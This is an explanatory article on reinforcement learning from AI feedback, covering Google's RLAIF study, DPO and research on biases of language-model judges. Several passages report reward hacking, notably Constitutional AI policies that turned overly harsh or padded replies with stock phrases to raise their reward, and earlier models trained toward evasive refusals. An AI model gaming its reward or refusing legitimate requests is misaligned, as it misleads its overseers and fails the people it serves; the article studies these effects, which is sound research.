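# Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback: Google's RLAIF Study and Research on AI Judges

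## How AI feedback replaces human labels in training

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using judgments from another language model, or sometimes the same one, about which answers are good. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses paid human raters instead. Researchers credit RLHF with much of the success of chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it as the dominant way to fit a model's outputs to human goals. RLHF is limited by the supply of human judgments, since a developer typically needs tens of thousands of them and may need new ones whenever the aims of the training change. A language model can produce judgments of the same form in almost any quantity.

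Most research on RLAIF is about whether AI judgments can replace human ones. Answering this requires knowing what is being replaced, because RLHF has three stages and the AI judge takes over different parts of them in different versions of RLAIF.

### The three stages of RLHF

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. This gives it grammar and a lot of knowledge, but leaves it inclined to reproduce whatever patterns the writing contains, including harmful ones. RLHF comes after this training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) set out the pipeline that later work follows and applied it to summarising Reddit posts.

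In one of their posts, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is the next day, with a girl he met at a festival a few days earlier. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and doesn't know what to bring. Two models summarised the post. Summary A mentions the beach, the recent meeting and the question of what to bring and do. Summary B adds that this is a first date, that he is cycling there and that he is nervous and excited, but never mentions the girl.

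In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example answers, here the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. But the training objective penalises an invented fact no more than a synonym that differs from the example's wording, and it trains the model to imitate bad examples as much as good ones. People also have to write the examples, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that they often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

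So the second stage collects comparisons. A rater reads the post and both summaries and picks, say, B. That choice is a preference label. Stiennon and colleagues gathered about 65,000 of them and used them to train a reward model, which is the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single number. For each labelled pair, training tries to make this loss small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

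Here $x$ is the post, $y_w$ the preferred summary, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.2, the gap is 1, the sigmoid is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would move them toward the rater's order.

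The formula assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores (the Bradley–Terry model in statistics). Since only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score does not change the predicted preferences, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. The labels are also noisy, even with careful raters, and the OpenAI researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons.

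The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The policy $\pi$ is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over posts $x$ and the summaries $y$ that the policy writes for them. The second penalizes the policy for drifting away from the SFT model, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. For a single summary, the penalty is $\beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)]$. If training has made the policy a hundred times more likely than the SFT model to write some summary, the penalty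 is $4.6\beta$, or 0.23 points of reward when $\beta$ is 0.05.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Outside that range, the reward model's scores are unreliable, and a policy can get high scores for poor text. This problem, called reward hacking, can occur whether the labels came from people or machines.

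*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used the same method to train InstructGPT on many kinds of written instructions, not just summaries.

### Where the AI judge goes

Standard RLAIF changes only the labelling in stage two. A language model reads the post and the two summaries and picks the better one. The reward model and reinforcement learning steps stay the same. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) call this canonical RLAIF in their Google study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

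In Google's RLAIF study, the AI judge gets a prompt with instructions, the post, both summaries, and a last line that ends in "Preferred Summary=". The researchers then record the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, which give more information than the choice alone. Because the order of the summaries can affect the judge's choice, they ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average the results. If the judge gives summary B a probability of 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the label for B is 0.6.

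A soft label like this slightly changes how the reward model is trained. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling however far apart the two scores move. The loss for a label of 0.6 is lowest when the sigmoid of the gap between the scores is 0.6, which is a gap of about 0.4, so the rewards reflect the judge's uncertainty.

There is a problem with canonical RLAIF that it shares with RLHF. The reward model learns from answers that an early version of the policy wrote, and as the policy changes, its answers look less and less like those. Lee and colleagues call the reward model "stale" at this point. One remedy is to train a new reward model every so often, which takes time. Their alternative, direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF), drops the reward model altogether. During reinforcement learning the judge reads each new answer and rates it from 1 to 10. The score is the average rating weighted by the judge's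 own probabilities,

$$s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i|y,x),$$

where $P(i|y,x)$ is the probability that the judge gives to rating $i$. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 yields 7.5. The researchers rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

A drawback of direct RLAIF is that the judge has to run throughout training. In canonical RLAIF, it labels the pairs only once, which makes it practical to use a large model. Google used its large PaLM 2 model for most of the labelling but a much smaller one for direct RLAIF, to save computing power.

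One can also drop the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the stage-three objective and note that its best possible policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words, take the SFT model's probability for each answer and scale it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives

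$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the reward model's loss uses only the gap between two rewards for the same post. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

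Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss, which makes B more likely relative to A. Pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly have the most effect. The loss doesn't depend on who picked B, so AI labels work without any change, although the standard version needs a single preferred answer and a 60/40 label has to be recorded simply as B. DPO also trains on a fixed batch of answers, so the judge doesn't evaluate the policy's answers as they change unless the developer samples and labels new ones, which is roughly how Meta's self-rewarding models work.

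| Method | What the judge supplies | When the judge runs | Reward model | How the policy learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical RLAIF | Preference labels on pairs | Before reinforcement learning | Yes | Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores |
| Direct RLAIF | A score for each new answer | Throughout reinforcement learning | No | Reinforcement learning on the judge's scores |
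| DPO on AI-labelled pairs | Preference labels on pairs | Before policy training | No | The DPO loss on the labelled pairs |

### How to put the question to a judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice of using a language model as a judge its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to rank chatbots, but the three judging formats they describe are also used in training.

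In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. This is a natural way to produce labels for canonical RLAIF and DPO. It scales badly with the number of answers, since six answers make 15 pairs and twenty make 190.

In single-answer grading, the judge model scores one answer at a time, as in direct RLAIF. This takes less compute than comparing answers, but it may miss small differences between two good answers, and the scores can shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

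Reference-guided grading adds a model solution to the judge's prompt. Zheng and colleagues tried it because GPT-4, their strongest judge, sometimes accepted wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. The wrong answer in the prompt seemed to mislead it. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate session and was then shown its own solution as the reference. The drop is large, though the sample is tiny.

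Long research reports usually have no reference solution to show the judge, so some recent work gives it a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular question. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge scores a report from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The weighted average of these scores makes up half of the reward, and format, citations and tool use make up the rest. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy writes the rubrics for its own training.

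### From Anthropic's experiment to production use

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They first had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. Then they had a model compare pairs of answers, each time under one of 16 principles drawn at random. This produced 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness, which they combined with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness to train a single reward model.

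"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used the judge's probabilities as soft labels, which worked much better than hard labels of 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and clamping them to between 40 and 60 percent worked best. Training for too long led to reward hacking, in which policies became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies to hostile prompts.

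Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because too much else differed. The AI-feedback policy started from the model that had already learned from its own revisions, while the human-feedback policy started from a plain pre-trained model. The human labels were also older, from a time when raters had tended to reward evasive refusals. The crowdworkers in the new test had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the question, so they judged the human-feedback model by a different standard from the one it was trained on.

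Anthropic had shown that AI labels could work when mixed with human labels, but had not compared the two with the rest of the training pipeline held nearly constant. Lee and colleagues at Google made that comparison and found that people liked policies trained on AI labels about as much as those trained on human labels, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue.

By mid-2025 Google was also using AI judgments in training its flagship models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report, describes using the model itself to help with quality control in fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, which a program can check, and "model-based generative rewards". A generative reward model writes a critique before giving its verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces this approach back to LLM-as-a-judge,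 and notes that researchers have moved from prompting such judges to training them, lately with reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than its 1.5 predecessor on LMArena, a leaderboard of human votes, but Google credits a combination of changes in data, computing power and algorithms, so the gain doesn't show how much the AI rewards contributed.

### Three kinds of evidence

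What an AI judge needs in order to replace human raters depends partly on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, for instance about whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Or they may have some authority over the outcome because they represent the public. Coyne is writing about human raters, but the distinction also matters for AI judges. An AI judge could fill either of the first two roles if its verdicts were accurate enough. Accuracy would not qualify it for the third, which depends on representing the public, so experiments on label quality cannot show whether an AI judge could fill that role.

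The most direct way to compare human and AI labels is to train one policy on each, keep everything else the same, and ask people which policy's answers they prefer. The result can show whether switching labels affected the finished model, but only for the task and AI judge tested.

Testing a judge on fixed answers takes much less compute than training a policy on its labels. Researchers run the judge on pairs that people have already compared and count how often it agrees with them. This measures the quality of the labels, not the quality of the policy they would produce. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels from different prompts. One matched human preferences in 77.9% of cases and the other in 74.2%, but the second led to the better policy.

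Some training runs use the judge's own scores as the reward, as in direct RLAIF. This constantly pushes the policy toward answers the judge overrates, a pressure that is absent when the judge is tested on fixed answers. Such a run can show whether the judge still works as a training target, but only if a different evaluator grades the result. If the same judge is used for both, a rising score alone doesn't show whether the answers are improving or the policy is reward hacking.

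## Training on AI labels compared with training on human labels

Google's study is still the main evidence that AI labels can train a policy as well as human labels. In that study, Lee and colleagues trained policies on both kinds of label for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in conversation, and replying harmlessly when a user asks for something dangerous. Liu and colleagues cite the study as evidence for this claim in their 2026 review.

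### How PaLM 2 labelled the answers

The researchers took existing datasets in which people had already chosen between two answers, and had PaLM 2 Large choose between the same answers. The summaries came from OpenAI's set of 92,000 comparisons, and the conversations came from two Anthropic datasets with over 40,000 training examples each. For each task, both reward models therefore learned from the same pairs of answers, and the only difference was whether people or PaLM 2 Large had labeled them.

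PaLM 2 labelled the summaries in two steps. The researchers first gave it definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asked it to explain which summary was better. They then added this explanation to the prompt and recorded PaLM 2's preference as a probability. The explanations were sometimes wrong. In one post, a Reddit user worries about losing a girlfriend who hasn't started college yet. One summary attributed the worry to her "lack of college graduation", but PaLM 2 misread this as a claim that she had graduated and marked the summary down.

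They then swapped the order of the two answers and repeated the process. Suppose answer A gets 0.7 in one order and 0.4 in the other, so the judge picks A once and B once. The label is the average, 0.55, which the reward model fits best with a score gap of 0.2 between the answers. If A had got 0.9 and 0.8, the label would be 0.85 and the best gap about 1.7. So when the order sways the judge, the pair mostly ends up with a weak label, which does less damage than a confident wrong one.

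The AI side of the experiment used some human labels to choose its prompts. Lee and colleagues tried about a dozen and kept the one that best matched human choices on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. For harmlessness, the best prompt had two worked examples and no explanation step, and asked which reply was *more* harmful. The human side also used some AI judgment, because a language model helped select the final version of each policy. The researchers had it compare answers from four high-reward candidates with the SFT model's, and they read about a dozen examples themselves.

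### What the raters preferred

All the policies were versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model than the labeller. Lee and colleagues prepared about 2,000 test cases, each with answers from several policies, and gave each case to three raters. For the summary and helpfulness tasks, the raters ranked the answers from best to worst, with no ties. For the harmlessness task, they marked each reply as harmful or harmless, because many replies were equally safe and therefore hard to rank.

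| Task | Measure | As rated | Length-corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarisation | RLAIF win rate over SFT | 71% | 59% |
| | RLHF win rate over SFT | 73% | 61% |
| | RLAIF win rate over RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue | RLAIF win rate over SFT | 63% | 61% |
| | RLHF win rate over SFT | 64% | 61% |
| | RLAIF win rate over RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue | Harmless replies, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
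| | Harmless replies, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| | Harmless replies, SFT | 64% | 64% |

RLAIF and RLHF showed no statistically significant difference on the first two tasks, but RLAIF did significantly better on harmlessness. This may be partly because PaLM 2 was asked almost the same question as the raters who judged the results, while the human labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had worked earlier and under different instructions. On every task, the human labels came from different people than those who judged the results, so the RLHF policies were trained on one group's preferences and graded by another group.

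Correcting for length removes more than half of the RL policies' lead over SFT on summaries, measured as win rate above 50%, but RLAIF and RLHF still score close together. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, compared with 132 for SFT. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which summary wins from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for equal lengths as the corrected win rate. They call the correction imperfect, and it assumes that the regression captures how length affects raters' choices. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither RLAIF nor RLHF meaningfully beat SFT after the correction.

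Although the two policies tied in the ratings, the researchers noticed differences when they read the summaries. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age the post never gave. The RLAIF policy wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with "How do I get over this?" when the poster had not asked this. These patterns may not hold in general, because the policies' scores did not differ significantly in a blind rating of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence.

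AI labels were also much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost \$0.06, based on GPT-4's 2023 prices for two passes, each with an 830-token prompt and a 61-token explanation. Google Cloud's human labelling service charged about \$0.11 per 50 words, or \$0.67 for a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. At these rates, labelling all 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about \$5,500 with AI and \$62,000 with human raters. These estimates exclude the cost of training the human raters and setting up the AI labelling.

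It's hard to know how far these results carry over to other models and tasks. PaLM 2 Extra-Small is weak by current standards, and short summaries and chat replies are easy to judge compared with a long legal analysis. The study also measured success by what paid raters preferred. If people tend to miss a certain kind of error, they will miss it both when labeling the training data and when grading the policy, so the experiment cannot detect it. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

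### A repeat with newer models

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, nearly repeated Google's test. They used OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's conversations again, but with GPT-4o as the labeller and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B as the policy. They trained the policy with DPO and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, do the final evaluation.

On summaries, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels beat the SFT model 59.2% of the time, and the one trained on the original human labels beat it 59.4% of the time. On conversations, the figures were 49.2% and 51.0%. With about 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, so the two policies tied again on both tasks. On conversations, neither was better than the SFT model it started from.

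The main results table in *RLTHF* shows a bigger advantage for human labels on conversations, with a win rate of 55.7% against 49.2% for AI labels. But Xu and colleagues had corrected those human labels by training a reward model on the originals and flipping every label that contradicted its scores. They flipped a quarter of the labels for conversations and a fifth for summaries. This correction raised the win rate on conversations by 4.7 points, while switching from the original human labels to AI labels lowered it by 1.8 points.

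Lee and colleagues at Google also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy that used human labels alone. The difference was not significant, and raters had no clear preference between the two policies.

Xu and colleagues had more success by choosing which pairs people should label. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then looked for pairs where the model's scores contradicted the label or were nearly equal for both answers, since GPT-4o is most likely to have mislabelled these. They replaced GPT-4o's labels with human ones on some of these pairs, trained a new reward model, and repeated the process. With human labels on 6–7% of the data, the final policies beat SFT 58.1% of the time on conversations and 62.3% on summaries. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs gave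 win rates of 52.5% and 59.8%. Not all of the gain comes from human corrections, because the method also drops many doubtful pairs when training its reward models. The researchers also simulated the human labelling by taking labels from the corrected dataset instead of hiring people.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports a similar pattern in the labels themselves. Unaided people had higher agreement rates than a language model alone, 81% against 75% on one measure and 76% against 63% on another. People and a language model working together, using similar past examples, reached 93% and 84%.

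### Why a less accurate reward model can train a better policy

Lee and colleagues tested their reward models on held-out human preferences and reported the results in the appendices to Google's paper. The models trained on human labels picked the preferred answer more often than those trained on AI labels in all three tasks: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness. Puzzlingly, this greater accuracy did not lead to better policies. The policies tied on summaries and helpful dialogue, and the AI-trained policy did better on harmlessness.

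This may be partly because the test favours human labels. The held-out preferences came from the same pool of raters as the training labels, so a reward model scores higher if it learns those raters' quirks, which Google's own raters may not have shared.

Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels, one with labels from a detailed prompt that asks for an explanation and the other with labels from a plain prompt. The detailed prompt's labels matched human choices slightly more often, but the reward model trained on them was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). It still led to the better policy, which raters preferred over the other 59% of the time, or 55% after length correction. This is only one pair of training runs, and such results vary. For example, a policy trained with the detailed prompt beat SFT 67% of the time in this evaluation and 71% in the main one.

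Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a possible explanation. Accuracy only measures whether a reward model puts answers in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because it raises the probability of an answer according to how much its reward exceeds the average. If every answer scores close to the average, the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues measure the spread with the reward variance,

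$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the policy $\pi$. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power $-1/3$.

Suppose a policy writes two summaries of a post equally often. One reward model scores the better summary 0.51 and the other 0.49, a variance of 0.0001. Another scores them 0.9 and 0.1, a variance of 0.16. Both models rank the summaries correctly, but the lower bound on training time is about twelve times as long for the first. The second could make mistakes on other answers and still improve the policy faster. The variance also depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so a reward model that works well for one policy may train another slowly.

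This could fit Google's result. Both policies trained for the same number of passes through the data, so slower learning would have produced a worse policy. Anthropic had found that step-by-step reasoning pushes a judge's probabilities toward 0 and 1, and a reward model trained on such labels would probably learn to spread its scores more widely. But this is a guess, since Lee and colleagues report the accuracy of their reward models but not the spread of the scores.

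Other experiments have found the same mismatch. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports six reward models that scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, while the policies they trained through reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Some other reward models that did well on the benchmark trained worse policies. These reward models had started from a different base model than the policy or had learned from unfamiliar prompts. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to which labels will train the better policy, at least among reward models that are all reasonably good.

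### Whether imitating the judge works as well

A strong model can also write good answers for the policy to imitate, which may be a better use of it than labelling pairs. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argued that much of the apparent benefit of RLAIF came from using a stronger model to label preferences than to write the fine-tuning answers. Developers of open models usually fine-tuned them on answers from GPT-3.5, then used GPT-4 to label preferences, so it was unsurprising that the second stage improved the policy.

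To test this, they fine-tuned several open models on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. In the RLAIF version, a model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts. On the rest, GPT-4 labeled which answer was better, the model's own or GPT-3.5's, and the model trained on these labels with DPO. In the simpler version, a model just imitated GPT-4's answers on all the prompts. GPT-4 then judged each model by comparing its answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

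RLAIF usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 worked as well as or better than RLAIF for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the initial answers and the preference labels, the labels added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the policy's own answers limit how much preference training can improve it. If nearly all of them are mediocre, even a perfect judge can only pick the best of them. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible actions, in which the teacher's typical action ranks around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference training improves the student but leaves it well short of the teacher, because the student almost never tries the best actions. Copying the teacher gives a higher average reward than preference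 training does.

The experiment has its own limits. DPO trained on a fixed batch of answers, so the policy never got labels on the better answers it might have written later. GPT-4 was both critic and evaluator, which should have helped RLAIF, since the policy was trained on the preferences of the model that scored it. Using GPT-4 as the evaluator could also have helped imitation, if GPT-4 favours answers that resemble its own. The experiment didn't train a policy on human feedback, and Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to RLHF, because people can often easily recognise an excellent answer that they would find hard to write.

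Google's study provides a test of the mismatch argument by repeating the summarisation experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller, which made the judge no bigger than the policy. Its labels matched human choices much less often than the large labeller's did and depended heavily on the order of the summaries. The resulting reward model was only 66.4% accurate. Raters still preferred the policy to SFT 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large labeller, and both figures were 59% after length correction.

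So AI feedback can help even without a stronger model to learn from. This result is still compatible with Sharma and colleagues' argument, which is about the gap between the judge and whoever wrote the SFT answers. Reddit users wrote those answers in Google's summarisation task, and raters preferred the main RLAIF policy's summaries to theirs 79% of the time. Even a small model may be better at comparing summaries than Reddit users are at writing them. Google did not train another policy to imitate summaries written by PaLM 2 Large, which it would have needed to do to settle the question.

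More recent work shows that preference training can improve a model even when imitating the preferred answers makes it worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers from models weaker than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Imitating the better answer in each pair lowered Llama's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. Imitation makes the model's output more like the better answer, while DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes that answer from the worse one. In a toy experiment, a smaller Llama model normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer. Imitating answers with 3 headings reduced this to 4.4, but training the model to prefer 3 headings over 2 increased it to 81, and nearly every word became a heading.

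Geng and colleagues then asked whether an AI judge was needed. They started from the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model with an average score of 57.2. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. DPO on these pairs raised the score to 63.4. When GPT-4o labelled the same pairs, the score was 62.9. Tülu 3's original preference data, which used answers from much larger models and about \$10,000 of GPT-4o labelling, gave 63.0.

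In the same experiments, DPO that treated the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as preferred helped more than imitating a 72-billion-parameter model's answers. That goes against Sharma and colleagues' result, but Tülu had already learned from strong models' answers, including GPT-4o's, and may have had little to gain from more imitation. The two studies also measured different things, since Geng and colleagues relied mostly on benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding rather than a judge's preferences. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also describes gains from DPO after extensive imitation. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 66.2 to 70.7 on a 2025 maths competition and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a coding benchmark, but got slightly worse at following precise instructions.

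Always preferring the larger model's answer doesn't work everywhere. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained an average of 3.2 points from the preference mixture built for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Allen Institute model, but less than 0.2 points from answers by a single pair of larger and smaller models. OLMo 2 1B gained only 0.5 to 0.7 points from such pairs.

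## How well AI judges agree with people, and where they are biased

The best-known test of AI judges against people is MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and every question has a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply.

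On answers to the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. Including those cases, and counting a changed verdict as a tie, lowers the figures to 66% and 63%.

| Raters compared | Without ties and changed verdicts | With them |
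| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and an expert | 85% | 66% |
| Claude-v1 and an expert | 85% | 54% |
| Two experts | 81% | 63% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

Leaving out ties hides most of the difference between judges. Claude-v1 matched GPT-4's 85% agreement, but on 648 votes rather than 859, because it gave a clear and consistent verdict less often. Similarly, on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time and Claude-v1 84% when ties were left out, but 64% and 53% when they were included. A developer could drop the uncertain pairs from a training set, but would lose more data with a weaker judge.

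GPT-4's lead over the experts comes partly from how the researchers count agreement. If three experts vote A, A and B, one of the three pairs of experts agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three experts. A judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual experts about 90% of the time, excluding ties.

When experts disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The experts found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and wanted to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points the experts had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

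Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the models that wrote the answers, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. In RLAIF the two answers often come from the same policy, so agreement there is probably closer to 70%.

### Google's tests of PaLM 2

Lee and colleagues measured how often PaLM 2 picked the same summary as OpenAI's human raters. The large version did so 78.0% of the time, the small one 73.8% and the extra-small one 62.7%. They compared this with an estimate that human raters agree with each other on 73–77% of such pairs. However, they tested PaLM 2 only on pairs where the human rater was confident, which are presumably easier, so the large model may agree with human raters less often than they agree with each other. Its best results were lower for conversations, at 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

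Asking PaLM 2 to explain its reasoning before choosing usually raised its agreement with people slightly. With a short prompt, agreement rose from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries and from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness. Adding worked examples helped only on harmlessness, where two examples raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. On summaries, eight examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The researchers suspected they had chosen bad examples, so they tried ten random ones, one at a time, and none beat the prompt without examples.

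They also tried sampling 16 explanations for each pair and averaging the resulting preferences, a method that often helps with reasoning problems. Here it lowered agreement with people from 78.0% to 76.2% with slightly varied explanations and to 72.8% with the most varied. In one of the more random explanations, PaLM 2 praised a summary for mentioning that some adopted kittens had Giardia, a parasite, when only the other summary named it.

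### Position bias

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first 75% of the time. Part of this bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A", since Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants.

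When GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, it called whichever answer came first "more detailed" and gave plausible reasons in both orders. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

This was a hard test, because even people might struggle to choose between two such similar answers. GPT-4 was consistent in 98.8% of cases when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. It was also far more consistent on maths and coding (86%) than on the humanities (36%).

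PaLM 2 also showed position bias. Lee and colleagues showed it each pair of responses in both orders and found that the large version chose the same slot both times for 18% of pairs, the small version for 21% and the extra-small version for 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always chose the first slot, while the two smaller ones favoured the second.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Google averaged the two preferences instead. With enough comparisons, asking once in a random order can also work, because the bias then helps each side equally often. Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judgments to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but didn't improve its agreement with people.

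In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025 and called their position bias negligible. Shown two identical answers, none favoured either position by more than 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first. But the 2023 judges also called identical answers ties, so this result doesn't show that the bias has gone away. Order still seemed to matter for real MT-Bench answers. When Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 twice and counted contradictions as ties, 32.8% of its verdicts were ties. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria cut this to 12.5%, which Soumik attributes to fewer contradictions. *JudgeSense*, a 2026 benchmark that Soumik cites, found that eight of nine judges had a habit of always choosing answer A.

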